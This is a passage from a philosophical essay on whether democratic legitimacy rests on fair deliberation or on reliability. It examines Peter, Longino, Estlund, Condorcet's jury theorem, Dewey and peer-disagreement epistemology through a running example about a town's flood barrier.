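Longino's conditions don't specify a correct outcome, but it doesn't follow that people should value them for their own sake. The rules of evidence in a criminal trial don't specify a correct verdict either, and lawyers still value them as a way to avoid mistakes. If epistemic fairness were valued for the same reason, Peter's theory would be imperfect proceduralism, because the reasons for choosing the procedure would depend on an independent standard.

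Some of Longino's readers take her conditions this way. Rolin (2021) counts them among the norms that scientific communities must follow to achieve their epistemic goals. Kitcher takes Longino to hold that good methods reliably produce representations that fit the world. Peter, by contrast, reads her as holding that there is "nothing beyond critically engaging with each other". Longino's essay on values supports Rolin and Kitcher more than Peter, because she says there that a public standard keeps its authority only as long as it serves the community's cognitive aims. She denies that truth alone can guide research, because communities always look for particular kinds of truth, but a community that looks for particular truths still cares whether it finds them. Peter's account of democracy is thus more strictly procedural than the theory she borrows from.

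However, a purely instrumental defence would be fragile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin Zollman built mathematical models of scientists who learn from one another's results. When each scientist heard from only two neighbours, the group was more likely to agree on the correct hypothesis than when everyone heard from everyone, because a fully connected group could settle too early on a mistake. Other modellers found that the effect disappears in larger groups, or when one hypothesis has a clearer advantage. The models concern how widely researchers share results, and nobody in them dismisses a tenant's evidence, so they do not test Longino's conditions directly. Still, they show that a community that cared only about truth would sometimes have reason to restrict discussion.

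Kitcher better explains what the conditions are for by separating two problems that he thinks Longino treats as one. In what he calls the Millian problem, researchers miss the correct hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are absent. For instance, before many women entered primatology in the 1970s, researchers studying dominance concentrated on fights between males. Female primatologists showed that males of apparently low rank could father many offspring by befriending females. The other problem concerns interests, because researchers may establish truths that matter only to some people, as when medical research concentrates on the diseases of rich countries.

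The flood agency has both problems. The question about the drains is factual, so an instrumentalist has as much reason as Peter to want the engineers to listen. The choice between counting buildings and counting people is more like the question of whether to remain a fishing town, which may have no correct answer before deliberation. Peter's account is most convincing for choices of this second kind.

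In the drains example, Peter can add that the woman would have a complaint if the engineers ignored her, even if the gauges would have proved her wrong. That seems right, but a critic can say that her complaint is about respect, which political fairness already covers, and not about knowledge. Peter needs a reason to call it epistemic. She offers one in a later article, *The procedural epistemic value of deliberation*, based on people's accountability to one another when they disagree.

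### Cranks, experts and deadlines

Tempered equality has to include the tenant with the flood diary without giving the same weight to a man who thinks the tides are a hoax. Under Longino's rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, any perspective is presumed able to contribute, but someone can lose equal standing by failing to engage with or respond to criticism. The engineers should therefore hear the man out and show him the tide records. If he keeps repeating himself without discussing them, they may stop answering him. The hydrologist's authority is also limited, because her training gives her no special say on whether a lost home matters more than a ruined kitchen.

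Kitcher complains that Longino only sketches this. He says she sees that letting uninformed people vote on scientific questions would be disastrous, but does not explain how to avoid it. There is no formula for how much authority a given amount of training earns, and someone has to decide who the experts are before anyone can weigh their opinions. Peter's phrase "unjustified epistemic privilege" has the same difficulty, because it allows for justified privilege and people will disagree about which privileges qualify.

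Political decisions have deadlines, which makes this harder. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (2001), an essay in the philosophy of education, tests Longino's view against the debate about AIDS in South Africa. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki appointed scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS to an official advisory panel, alongside mainstream researchers. Longino could say that the deniers had lost their equal standing by failing to answer years of replies. But Mbeki presented them as victims of an intolerant orthodoxy, a wrong that tempered equality is meant to prevent. People went without treatment while the dispute over which description was right continued.

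Longino recognises the problem of urgency. She notes that people who design nuclear waste stores cannot leave the strength of their materials uncertain, but that acting too early on a single set of estimates could also be catastrophic. An agency in that position has to end the discussion at some point, and her conditions give it little guidance about when.

### Who decides whether criticism has been answered?

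The rule about cranks works only if somebody can tell who has failed to respond, and the parties will often disagree about that. Hicks describes a bad case of this in the dispute over hereditarianism, the attempt to explain racial disparities by innate biological differences. Hereditarians say that a taboo keeps their work out of mainstream journals and that their opponents are the ones who refuse to answer criticism. Hicks thinks the taboo is a myth, because mainstream journals have regularly published such work. Two hereditarians have replied that the evidence of a taboo is how much hostility the work attracts. A judge would need to master large technical literatures to establish who has answered whom, and then defend the choice of measure.

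Hicks also concludes that the appeal to uptake misses the point. Nazi scientists are objectionable because they are Nazis, not because they are slow to answer criticism, and a scientific community may marginalise them on moral grounds. Peter can accept this more easily than Longino, because political fairness already requires people to treat one another as equals. She can object to a racist's denial that some citizens have equal standing without first checking how well he has answered his critics. Hicks points out that anyone who excludes people on moral grounds gives up neutrality between values. Peter could reply that she respects only reasonable pluralism, which does not include people who deny others an equal part in the discussion. That deals with the outright racist but does not help with ordinary disputes about whether someone has answered a criticism well enough.

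In the barrier case, the agency and the tenants may disagree about whether the agency answered the tenants. If the agency decides, it is judging its own case. If the council appoints an independent reviewer, people can ask whether the reviewer heard both sides fairly, and the same question arises for anyone who checks the reviewer. Judges who rule on a disputed election count can also be biased, and communities manage this by having more than one body check the result. Longino has a similar idea. She distinguishes a narrow sense of justification, in which a claim has survived criticism from every perspective inside a community, from a broad sense that includes perspectives outside it. Even a community that argues well will not question the assumptions all its members share, and may become more confident in them. Engineers from another agency, or tenants from another town, might see at once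 that the model leaves people out.

A public record would also make some failures easy to detect. If the agency had to list each objection beside its reply, anybody could see that the reply to the woman from the riverside did not mention drains. Cases where the agency has answered, but the two sides disagree about how good the answer is, would still be harder to judge. Peter's theory makes legitimacy depend on conditions that people can dispute in good faith, so the legitimacy of some decisions will stay uncertain for as long as those disputes last.

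### Fair hearings and missing words

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker came to similar ideas by starting from the person who goes unheard. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) she describes two ways people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility, as when the council assumes that the woman from the riverside cannot understand drainage. In hermeneutical injustice, a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves people unable to make sense of their own experience or explain it to others. Fricker's best-known example is women who endured sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

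Testimonial injustice is close to a breach of tempered equality. Hicks reports that Kristina Rolin interprets Longino's condition this way, as ruling out ideologies that undermine a person's authority through prejudice about social identity. The emphasis still differs, because Fricker asks how a hearer wrongs a particular speaker and finds much of the remedy in the virtues of individual hearers, while Longino and Peter set conditions for how a whole community argues. An agency could employ no prejudiced engineers and still have no forum where tenants can question the model.

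Hermeneutical injustice is harder for Peter to accommodate. Pottle argues in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* that when the concepts people bring to a debate mostly reflect the perspectives of advantaged groups, marginalised citizens struggle to make themselves heard even under the best deliberative rules. Pottle traces part of the problem to the institutions of mass communication. Suppose the town's newspapers have for years reported every flood only as a financial loss. The tenants at the quay may then describe their own losses in the same terms, as a carpet and a fridge, and have no accepted way to say what moving three times in five years does to a family. Longino's demand that communities cultivate dissenting views would help them somewhat, but the agency cannot undo years of such reporting in one hearing. If Peter extends epistemic fairness to the press, she faces the political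 egalitarian's dilemma again, because citizens are supposed to decide for themselves how to organise and pay for newspapers.

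## Why not also require that the procedure tends to be right?

A town could meet every condition of political and epistemic fairness and still build its flood barrier at the wrong inlet. If one site really is better, residents might want a fair procedure that also tends to find it. The philosopher David Estlund builds his theory of democracy around this requirement. Peter considers his theory the most plausible version of the truth-seeking view she rejects.

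### A procedure that can be wrong and still bind people

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) starts from two claims that many defenders of democracy avoid. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever people think of them, and some people know better than others which these are. But he denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Democracy*, Cerovac (2015) defends a similar theory and describes Peter as denying that there are true independent standards for political decisions. This overstates her view, because she can accept that one site is better as long as the legitimacy of the town's choice does not depend on picking it.

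Estlund rejects rule by experts because he thinks nobody may hold power over others without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He leaves open exactly which points of view qualify. People who believe that their race is entitled to rule do not, but a point of view can be false and still qualify. He gives the example that even if the pope has direct access to God's will, a state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, one resident may be the wisest judge of how to weigh homes against the harbour, but her neighbours can reasonably doubt it.

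Joseph Raz gives knowledge a larger role. His "normal justification thesis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, holds that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by relying on your own judgement. A hydrologist might therefore have authority over when residents evacuate. Estlund's worry about who counts as an expert is weaker here, because residents can check past flood warnings against the tides, whereas they have no similar record for checking who is wise about the harbour.

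Having excluded experts, Estlund selects a procedure in three steps.

1. Keep only the procedures that people could justify to all qualified points of view.
2. Discard any that do no better than a random choice.
3. From the rest, choose the one that is best at finding correct decisions, or one close to it.

Estlund expects the result to be a form of democracy whose decisions bind people even when they are wrong, because the procedure tends to be right. His model is the criminal trial. A jailer who frees a convicted prisoner because he privately believes in her innocence acts wrongly, at least within limits, even if she is innocent. But if juries decided by lot, it is hard to see why jailers should respect their verdicts. Similarly, a citizen may have to pay an unjust tax if the legislature aired her objections and the system generally works well. But a law that took the vote from a minority,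 or punished criminals by boiling them in oil, would bind nobody. Estlund offers no general theory of where the limits of this authority lie.

Most citizens never agreed to this arrangement. Estlund argues that a refusal to consent can be void, just as consent given under threat is void. Suppose a neighbour who has often helped you needs your help cleaning her garage under her direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, he thinks you are obliged to follow her instructions whether or not you agree. He holds that citizens would likewise be wrong to refuse a system needed for just laws. But he concedes that a wrongful refusal is sometimes effective, since someone who wrongly refuses to lend her car keeps her right to it. His argument therefore depends on treating a duty to obey differently from a claim on someone's property, which critics can question.

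Estlund contrasts his theory with "correctness theories", on which a decision is legitimate only if it is correct. If a democracy is right seven times out of ten, a correctness theorist has to say that three of those ten decisions bind no one. Estlund can say that all ten are binding, except any that go beyond the limits. He attributes a correctness theory to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who told outvoted citizens to conclude that they had been mistaken. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund objects to this demand with a thought experiment. Imagine a pack of 1,000 cards, each with a moral claim on which you have no firm view, and suppose you know that 999 of the claims are true. You draw one stating that doctors may sometimes help patients to die. Estlund doubts that the odds alone give you good reason to accept it. In his later book he admits that the case is puzzling,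 because it makes little sense to call a claim certainly true and not believe it. But his own theory requires outvoted citizens only to comply, so it does not depend on solving the puzzle.

### Can large numbers supply the knowledge?

Estlund's argument requires only that democracy do better than chance, and Condorcet's jury theorem appears to show that it can do much better. The theorem applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose three councillors each have a 60% chance of being right. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (three possible pairs, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 councillors, the figure rises to about 98%, because the share of correct votes in a large group is usually close to 60% and hardly ever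 falls below half.

| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% | 48.5% | 42% | 26% | 2% |

Hélène Landemore and others use results of this kind to defend democracy. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Landemore values majority rule partly for its tendency to produce smart decisions, and traces this argument back to Condorcet. But the theorem requires voters to be competent, which in the simplest version means that each is more likely than not to be right. The bottom row of the table shows what happens to a large group whose members are slightly less competent than that. Voters must also be independent, so that one voter's being right does not make it more likely that another is. Suppose 101 residents divide almost equally between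 three newspapers and vote as their paper advises, and each paper is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only when at least two of the papers are, which happens 64.8% of the time, the same as for three independent voters.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that the two conditions are also hard to satisfy together. Suppose the whole town relies on one survey of the sea bed. Averaged over all the surveys the town might have had, good and bad, each resident may be right more often than not, but their errors are linked, because a bad survey misleads everybody. If we hold fixed the survey they actually have, their remaining errors may be independent, but when that survey is bad, most of them will probably be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, conclude that huge groups appear infallible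 only because of unjustified premises, though they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

Estlund is less worried about independence. Voters can follow the same commentator to some extent and still be statistically independent if they have some skill in judging when to follow. He mainly doubts voters' competence. People with systematic prejudices can easily do worse than a coin flip. And if two parties always vote against each other and one is right 55% of the time, the other is right only 45% of the time.

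He also points out that even "random" competence depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the town votes on whether to build a barrier, and "yes" could mean the marina, the quay or both. A random guess has a 50% chance of being right if there are two options, but 25% if there are four. Residents who do better than chance among the four might still fall well short of 50% on the yes-or-no question, so we can't assume they will pass it. Small advantages also add up more slowly when a vote offers three options. If 1,001 voters each have a 34% chance of choosing the right option and a 33% chance of choosing each of the wrong ones, the right option wins only 49% of the time.

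Finally, the theorem doesn't represent discussion. Estlund illustrates this with the fable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. If each votes on whether the thing is an elephant, nearly all will vote no, but they could work out the answer by telling one another what they feel.

Estlund therefore looks to the conditions of discussion as the source of democracy's modest reliability. In his earlier essay, he suggests that everyone should be allowed to take part and should sincerely address a shared conception of justice. Participants should weigh arguments without regard to who makes them, have easy access to one another's views and represent a variety of life experiences. They should also be literate, healthy and safe enough to have time for politics. Much of this overlaps with the conditions of fair criticism that Peter takes from Longino. Estlund and Peter could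 therefore often approve of the same public meeting, though Estlund's reason would be that such meetings tend to lead to better answers.

Requiring that the procedure tends to be right gives Estlund a problem of evidence that Peter avoids. The thesis *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that real democracies do no better than a coin flip at selecting correct policies. To settle whether this is true, people would have to agree on which policies are correct, and they don't. But an observer can detect at least some failures of fairness without that agreement.

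### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund adds a reliability requirement because he thinks fairness alone cannot explain why people want democracy. Choosing laws by coin toss would be perfectly fair, since nobody would have more influence than anyone else, and much cheaper than an election, yet almost nobody would accept laws made that way. Estlund infers that people want the procedure to take account of citizens' views because they expect this to produce better decisions than a coin toss.

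Peter replies that a coin cannot form preferences or set an agenda. This answers a proposal to replace deliberation with a coin toss, but Estlund had already described a harder case, the "post-deliberative coin flip", in which citizens deliberate fully and then choose at random among all the options that still have any support.

Suppose that after a long debate, 800 of 1,000 residents want new drains and a low wall, 150 want a high wall and 50 want to do nothing. Deciding by coin flip (strictly, a three-way lottery) would give each option a one-in-three chance. The residents have formed their preferences and set the agenda together, so the constructive function of democracy seems intact, but the lottery still looks like a poor way to decide.

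Peter's 2008 paper does not discuss this case, but her argument from agency supplies an answer. Respect for agency requires that people take part in choosing their arrangements as well as evaluating them. Under the lottery, once each option has one supporter, a resident who persuades 700 neighbours has no effect on the choice. A proceduralist can object to that without claiming that the 800 are right. Estlund would say that this objection tacitly relies on a standard for outcomes, namely that they should reflect what more people support. But that standard concerns how the decision was made and does not identify a good decision in advance, so it isn't procedure-independent in Peter's sense.

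Peter has more trouble excluding another lottery, Estlund's "Queen for a Day", in which a randomly chosen voter makes each decision. The drains would then have an 80% chance of being chosen, persuading neighbours would improve an option's prospects, and every resident would have an equal chance of deciding. Peter expects citizens who remain divided to vote, but her conditions don't clearly explain why they should count the votes rather than draw one from a hat. Estlund can prefer majority voting only if it performs better, and he admits that he cannot be sure it does. He also thinks it would be no embarrassment if the lottery turned out to be preferable. Peter could say the same, so this case does little to decide between them.

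Peter does accept a weaker form of the coin objection. She thinks democrats who appeal only to fairness include deliberation in their theories but do not make clear what people gain from learning together. She thinks the same criticism applies to Estlund, because he uses knowledge only to choose among procedures. In his theory, learning together helps explain why a town should choose democracy over a lottery, but it is not part of what makes the town's decisions legitimate.

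Estlund's best response is to ask what "learning" means if it does not involve getting closer to the truth. He considers a school committee planning a prom, whose members come to understand the reasons for and against their options but do not make better decisions as a result. Estlund grants that this understanding has some value but doubts that it has enough to justify organising a whole society's lawmaking around it. If someone says that the members now recognise better reasons, he asks what makes those reasons better, if not an independent standard.

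Some defenders of Habermas hold that a procedure can matter to the quality of its results without being a tool for finding good ones. On this constitutive view, the right kind of procedure is part of what makes a result reasonable. *The ideal and reality of epistemic proceduralism* (2017) defends a constitutive model as an alternative to the instrumental one, and argues that Estlund misreads Habermas as an instrumentalist. Some versions of the constitutive view define a correct decision as whatever an ideal discussion would produce. Estlund replies that real discussions must then be judged by how closely their results match those of the ideal one, which is a standard independent of the real discussion. Peter avoids this reply because she places legitimacy in the actual deliberation, but she still has to explain why that deliberation counts as learning.

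The constructive function of deliberation gives Peter a reason to prefer it to a coin toss when the question is whether to remain a fishing town, where there may be no earlier fact to find. It helps less with the drains, where learning seems valuable largely because what residents learn is true. If public meetings left people no better informed about drains than a random guess would, it would be odd to praise the meetings as learning. Peter can explain, without appealing to results, why deliberation is better than a coin toss, but for factual questions her explanation is incomplete unless she can show that fair criticism has epistemic value even when it does not make people more accurate.

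### Is lasting dissent a mistake?

Peter objects that truth-seeking theories treat lasting dissent as error. This is true of Rousseau, who asks outvoted citizens to accept that they were wrong, and of a variant of the jury theorem in which voters treat one another's opinions as evidence and revise their own. If one blind man correctly suspects that he is touching an elephant and the others all say no, he will abandon his view if he follows a rule of updating on the majority's opinion.

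It is much less fair to Estlund. He lets outvoted citizens keep believing that the majority is wrong, and he thinks that protecting dissent helps the public find and correct its errors over time. Peter concedes that he makes room for mistakes. She still objects that he values diverse views only as a means to better decisions, but Mill's defence of free speech shows that this is a strong reason to protect them.

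Error correction does not explain one kind of dissent. Suppose the town votes to give up its harbour and a minority keeps campaigning to save it. If the question has no independently correct answer, neither side is in error, and the campaign keeps open an option that the town may later want. Peter describes this better than someone who thinks every political question has a correct answer. Estlund does not need to think so, since he assumes only that for many choices some options are better than others. He could leave the harbour to fair procedure alone, but he would then need a way to tell which questions can be settled that way. People will disagree about that too, because some will think that abandoning the fishermen is simply unjust.

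### Policies as experiments

Elizabeth Anderson defends John Dewey's model of democracy in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), and thinks that epistemic democrats can give dissent a central place by following it. Dewey thought of inquiry as an attempt to solve problems that affect people's lives, and saw no difference in principle between scientific and political inquiry. He rejected what he called the "spectator theory of knowledge", on which knowing is like looking at fixed objects in a mirror.

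On Dewey's model, a town treats a policy as an experiment. Residents with different experiences describe the problem, discuss solutions, vote to try one and observe what happens. If the new wall keeps out the sea but traps rainwater behind it, the people whose cellars flood will protest, and the council can change the design or lose the next election. Anderson argues that this model captures three features of democracy better than the jury theorem does: the diversity of participants, the interaction between discussion and voting, and feedback from elections and protests. Her example is community forestry groups in South Asia. According to the abstract of the article's Spanish version, *Epistemología de la Democracia* (2022), these groups hampered their own ability to learn by suppressing women's participation.

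Dewey also had a moral reason for including everyone. He thought that people who try to advance the common good without the active participation of those they mean to help will achieve something neither good nor common. Peter agrees with much of this, but she objects that Dewey has to assume shared goals. The problem is easiest to see when an experiment has mixed results. Suppose a barrier halves the number of flooded homes but halves the fishing catch. Homeowners may call it a success and fishermen a failure, and more observation will not settle who is right.

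Peter uses a distinction of Christine Korsgaard's to explain how her view still differs from Dewey's. Something can be valuable as an end and still get its value from something else. On her reading, Dewey values democratic inquiry as an end as well as a means, but its value comes from the common good it helps bring about. In her own theory, fair deliberation has epistemic value of its own, and it makes decisions legitimate even among people who never come to share a goal.

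The objection identifies a real limit of Anderson's model, but it does not show that the model is unusable. People who disagree about the harbour can still agree that water in a cellar is a problem. Dewey also thinks democratic procedures help citizens work out their goals, so he does not assume that they agree on them beforehand. The difficulty arises only where goals still conflict after discussion. In those cases Peter has the advantage, because she can explain why a decision binds both sides without claiming that it solved their common problem.

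But Peter's own theory also relies partly on shared goals. She adopts Longino's requirement of public standards, which is meant to make criticism relevant to the goals of the inquiring community. If homeowners and fishermen have no goals in common, it is unclear which standards they can use to criticise each other's claims. Peter can answer that the standards are open to criticism too, so the fishermen may challenge the town's way of measuring success. Dewey's followers can likewise answer that goals are open to criticism. On this point the two theories disagree less about how people should argue than about whether their arguments must eventually improve people's lives for the results to have authority.

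## Can deliberation have epistemic value without improving accuracy?

When residents discuss whether to remain a fishing town, there may be no correct answer before they deliberate. But whether the drains flood the quay is a question of fact, and Peter still has to explain what discussing it adds to inquiry if nobody ends up better informed. She does so in *The procedural epistemic value of deliberation* (2013) and applies her explanation to politics in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy* (2016). Longino's influence is still visible, but both papers rest on the epistemology of disagreement, which studies how people should respond when equally good judges disagree with them.

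In Peter's terms, deliberation has instrumental epistemic value if it makes people's beliefs more accurate, and procedural epistemic value if its value for inquiry does not reduce to its results. She admits that the procedural kind may sound paradoxical, because a discussion could then have epistemic value even if it left participants further from the truth.

### Two friends and a restaurant bill

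Two friends who often eat together and split the bill are equally good at mental arithmetic. One evening, one calculates that they owe £26 each and the other gets £28. Peter, who adapts the case from the philosopher David Christensen, thinks that both should suspend belief, even though neither has found an error in her own sum. Each has only learned that someone just as good at arithmetic got a different answer.

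The friends are epistemic peers, meaning that each thinks the other is as likely as she is to make a mistake on the question. Peers need not have the same qualifications or information, and two people can be peers on one subject but not on another. A person can still discount a peer's answer when there is reason to think the peer is more likely to be wrong on that occasion. If the other friend had said £280 each, far more than the whole bill, the first could have kept her own answer of £26. A scientist who has double-checked her calculations can discount the result of a colleague who admits that he was in a hurry.

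Suppose each friend gets 95% of bills right and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 dinners, each would be the only one right about 47 times, and both would be wrong two or three times. They would therefore disagree at about 97 dinners, and the first friend would be right at slightly fewer than half of them. So hearing "£28" should lower her confidence in her own answer from 95% to a little less than 50%.

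### A disagreement that talking does not settle

Political disagreements are often harder to settle than disagreements that friends can resolve with a calculator. In Peter's main example, a committee of experts and politicians is preparing a minimum wage policy, and its members disagree about whether the policy will significantly increase unemployment. Even the experts disagree, although they have all considered the evidence. People also disagree about this in parliament, universities, the media and families. One citizen reads the arguments and concludes that the policy will put many people out of work, while her neighbour reads them and concludes that it will not. They talk it over, and neither can show that the other has made a mistake.

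Peter calls this a "peer disagreement writ large". She thinks each neighbour now has a reason to respond to the other's claim and to consider revising her own belief. This is her accountability thesis. People who want to know the truth are always answerable to it, but peers in a lasting disagreement are also answerable to each other.

She compares the idea to the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of moral demands. If a man is standing on your foot and you tell him to move, your demand gives him a reason because you have the authority to make it. Darwall thinks that reasons for belief are different, because they depend on what is true. When a hydrologist tells residents how high the tide will be, they should believe her because she has responded properly to the evidence, and the authority is one-sided. Peter argues that the authority between the neighbours is mutual, since each has to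 treat the other as a source of valid claims. She grants that the parallel with the foot is incomplete, because the neighbours' claims also depend on the truth they both seek.

She tentatively lists three conditions for this relationship. Peers must recognise each other as equals, so that neither gives her own belief extra weight just because it is hers. They must be willing to discuss the question and set out their evidence. And they must respond adequately to each other's evidence and claims. Like Longino's conditions, these do not refer to a correct answer.

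Peter concludes that a peer has a reason to adjust her belief whether or not the adjustment makes it more accurate. This is true in a single case. If the bill really came to £26 each, the first friend's belief became less accurate when she stopped being sure of it. But a homeowner also has a reason to buy insurance in a year when her house does not burn down, even though insurance is valuable only because houses sometimes burn. On the 97 evenings of disagreement, a friend who stayed 95% sure would be wrong more than half the time. Losing confidence makes her more accurate on the whole, and an instrumentalist can explain her reason to adjust by that gain in accuracy.

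The reason to adjust does not require a second person. If two equally reliable gauges in the same drain gave different readings, an engineer should trust each of them less, although she owes the gauges nothing. But a person, unlike a gauge, can also ask for an answer. Peter's conditions about discussion and response, the more distinctive part of her thesis, apply here. They also help explain why the woman from the riverside seemed to have a complaint if the engineers ignored her, even if the gauge readings would have shown she was wrong. Peter can criticize the engineers for inquiring badly and being right by luck, as well as for their manners.

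### May peers simply stand firm?

Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when their beliefs conflict, for example when one neighbour is 80% sure that the minimum wage policy will eliminate many jobs and the other is only 20% sure.

| View | Where the neighbours may end up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | Still at 80% and 20% | A belief is justified by how its holder handled the evidence, and a peer's opinion adds nothing |
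| Total evidence | Usually closer together, by an amount that depends on all the evidence | The disagreement is a further piece of evidence, to weigh with the rest |
| Conciliatory | Closer together, say at 65% and 35% | Each has a reason to move that is at least partly independent of her original reasoning |
| Equal weight, a strict conciliatory view | Both at 50% | Neither has a reason to favour her own belief |

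Peter argues that she does not have to choose between the total-evidence view, defended by Thomas Kelly (who has also defended the steadfast view), and the conciliatory view, held by Christensen and Adam Elga, because both sometimes require peers to adjust. But the choice affects how substantial her thesis is. On the total-evidence view, a neighbour's disagreement works much like a different result from a calculator, to which nobody is accountable. On the conciliatory view, the peer's own standing plays a more direct role. Peter leans towards that view because people are fallible and often fail to respond well to their evidence, however hard they try.

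Peter writes that if the steadfast view is correct, the case for procedural epistemic value "is closed from the start". In her 2016 chapter, she sides with what she describes as the majority in rejecting that view, but admits that her argument is "somewhat hostage" to the research on disagreement, which has not settled the matter. *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends the conciliatory view but concedes that a more basic question remains open, namely whether evidence about our own reliability should change our beliefs about the subject itself. Barker, in *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, argues that someone who has a certain kind of trust in her own way of forming beliefs may rationally stand firm. In a later article on self-trust, Peter replies that disagreement with peers is itself a reason to reconsider how far we trust ourselves.

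Her position has also become less demanding. In *Epistemic norms of political deliberation*, Peter (2020) proposes a "responsiveness norm", under which a contribution to political debate is valid only if the speaker has responded appropriately to disagreement about it. The norm leaves open whether only disagreement with peers counts, and whether disagreement with a peer always requires the speaker to become less confident. She accepts that public controversies can remove the pressure for people to move their views closer together. People's views about Brexit, for instance, are hard to separate from their views about who is a good judge of it, so each side in effect thinks the other's view is obviously wrong.

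This weaker norm rules out dogmatists who ignore everyone else, and it could hold even if the steadfast view were right. The neighbours would then owe each other a hearing and an explanation but not a change of mind. A steadfast philosopher can accept this, since a hearing might reveal evidence that one neighbour had missed. But she would say that once the neighbours have shared their evidence, any duty to keep answering each other is moral rather than epistemic. So the claim that deliberation has epistemic value of its own does depend on rejecting the steadfast view, as Peter said in 2013.

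### Citizens are rarely peers

Even if peers should conciliate, most citizens know much less about labour markets than an economist does. Peter agrees that such inequalities are often massive and justified. She replies that her argument covers only disagreements in which people can sensibly regard each other as peers, and that her definition of a peer does not require equal training. A question may be too broad for anyone to be an expert on it, or the relevant information may be scattered among many people, as when an economist knows the studies and a café owner knows whom she would lay off.

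In a footnote to the 2016 chapter, Peter suggests that her argument does not require people to be peers. It would be enough for them to give one another some credibility, because each would then owe the others some response. This makes the argument apply much more widely but changes its conclusion. Suppose an economist answers yes-or-no questions about employment correctly 90% of the time and her neighbour 70% of the time, with independent errors. In 27% of cases only the economist is right (0.9 × 0.3), and in 7% only the neighbour is (0.7 × 0.1). When they disagree, the economist is therefore right about 79% of the time. Her confidence should fall from 90% to 79%, and her neighbour's from 70% to 21%, so he should conclude that he was probably wrong.

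Both have a reason to respond, but they no longer share authority equally. An equal vote seems a natural way to settle a dispute between two people who are equally likely to be right, but if one is much more likely to be right, Mill's scheme of giving extra votes to the educated fits better. Peter can still defend equal votes by appealing to political fairness, but she cannot derive them from mutual credibility.

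Others redefine "peer". *Proceduralism and the Epistemic Dilemma of Supreme Courts* argues that citizens should recognise one another as epistemic peers whatever their abilities. On this view, experts may be less likely to make mistakes, but they must justify their claims to laypeople because they can still be wrong. This secures equality by making peerhood a form of mutual respect, which is close to what political fairness already requires. The mere possibility of error also does not determine how far an expert should change her mind.

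People may also be poor judges of who their peers are. *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment* (Betts 2023) criticises philosophers for offering advice about idealised cases as though people could apply it to real ones. The friends at the restaurant have split bills for years, but political opponents seldom have such a record and may judge each other's reliability by whether they agree. Peter's 2020 chapter adds a norm against discounting people's claims because of prejudice about their social identity, but a voter can underrate her opponents without such prejudice.

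The political philosopher Jason Brennan uses the idea that procedures matter in themselves against democracy. As Peter explains in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* (2016), Brennan argues that it is unjust for an incompetent electorate to make decisions that seriously affect people's lives. He objects to how the decision is made, so his objection would stand even if the voters happened to choose well. Peter answers that defenders of deliberation should ask whether citizens can learn, not just how much they know now. That is a fair reply on behalf of citizens who deliberate, but it does little to defend those who vote without listening to anyone.

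### The bridge and the town engineer

Peter's 2016 chapter also argues that truth-seeking defences of democracy defeat themselves. In her example, a town is considering whether to build a bridge, and the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer, who has the expertise to judge this, concludes that it would. Peter thinks the engineer's verdict appears sufficient to make the decision legitimate, and that a vote on the bridge's stability would be redundant or even crazy.

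She develops the example into what she calls the authority dilemma, which she traces to a remark by the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. The dilemma applies most directly to the correctness theory, which holds that a decision is legitimate only if it is correct.

1. To tell whether a decision is legitimate, someone must be able to judge whether it is correct.
2. That person's authority must come from the facts and not from the democratic procedure.
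3. If there is such a person, the community can do what she says, but then it is not deciding democratically.
4. If the community insists on voting, it must defend the vote on grounds other than knowledge, such as equality.

Peter argues that Estlund faces the same dilemma, although he asks only for a procedure that all qualified points of view can accept as about the best at finding correct decisions. She considers two ways to read this. The first is that a procedure counts as the best because all qualified people accept it. But then the standard depends on acceptance, and Estlund wants it to be independent. The second is that the procedure is best because it most often finds the independently correct answer, and qualified people are those who recognise this. But then somebody must know which answers are correct in order to judge the procedure, and the town could ask that person instead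 of deliberating.

This last step is too quick, because people can know that a procedure is reliable without knowing the answer to the question in front of them. After seeing which of its bridges stood and which fell over fifty years, a town might discover that one way of approving bridges works better than another, even if nobody could have predicted each result. Hannon defends epistemic democrats in a similar way in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*. He suggests judging democracy by its record on less controversial questions and extrapolating to the disputed ones, or asking whether its decisions improve on the existing situation. The extrapolation is open to doubt, since a procedure that is good at preventing famines may not be good at weighing homes against a harbour, but Hannon shows that the defence is not incoherent.

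Estlund can also reply that he never meant to defend democracy on epistemic grounds alone, since he excludes rule by experts for a moral reason. The dilemma is a serious problem for the correctness theory but a less serious one for his mixed theory.

Peter's bridge case is persuasive partly because she simplifies it. In the version in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*, everyone agrees that the engineer is competent, which removes Estlund's worry about who counts as an expert, and stability is the only relevant consideration. Residents of a real town would also disagree about the cost, the route and whose houses to demolish. The engineer would then have special authority over only one premise of the decision.

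### Where pure proceduralism still holds

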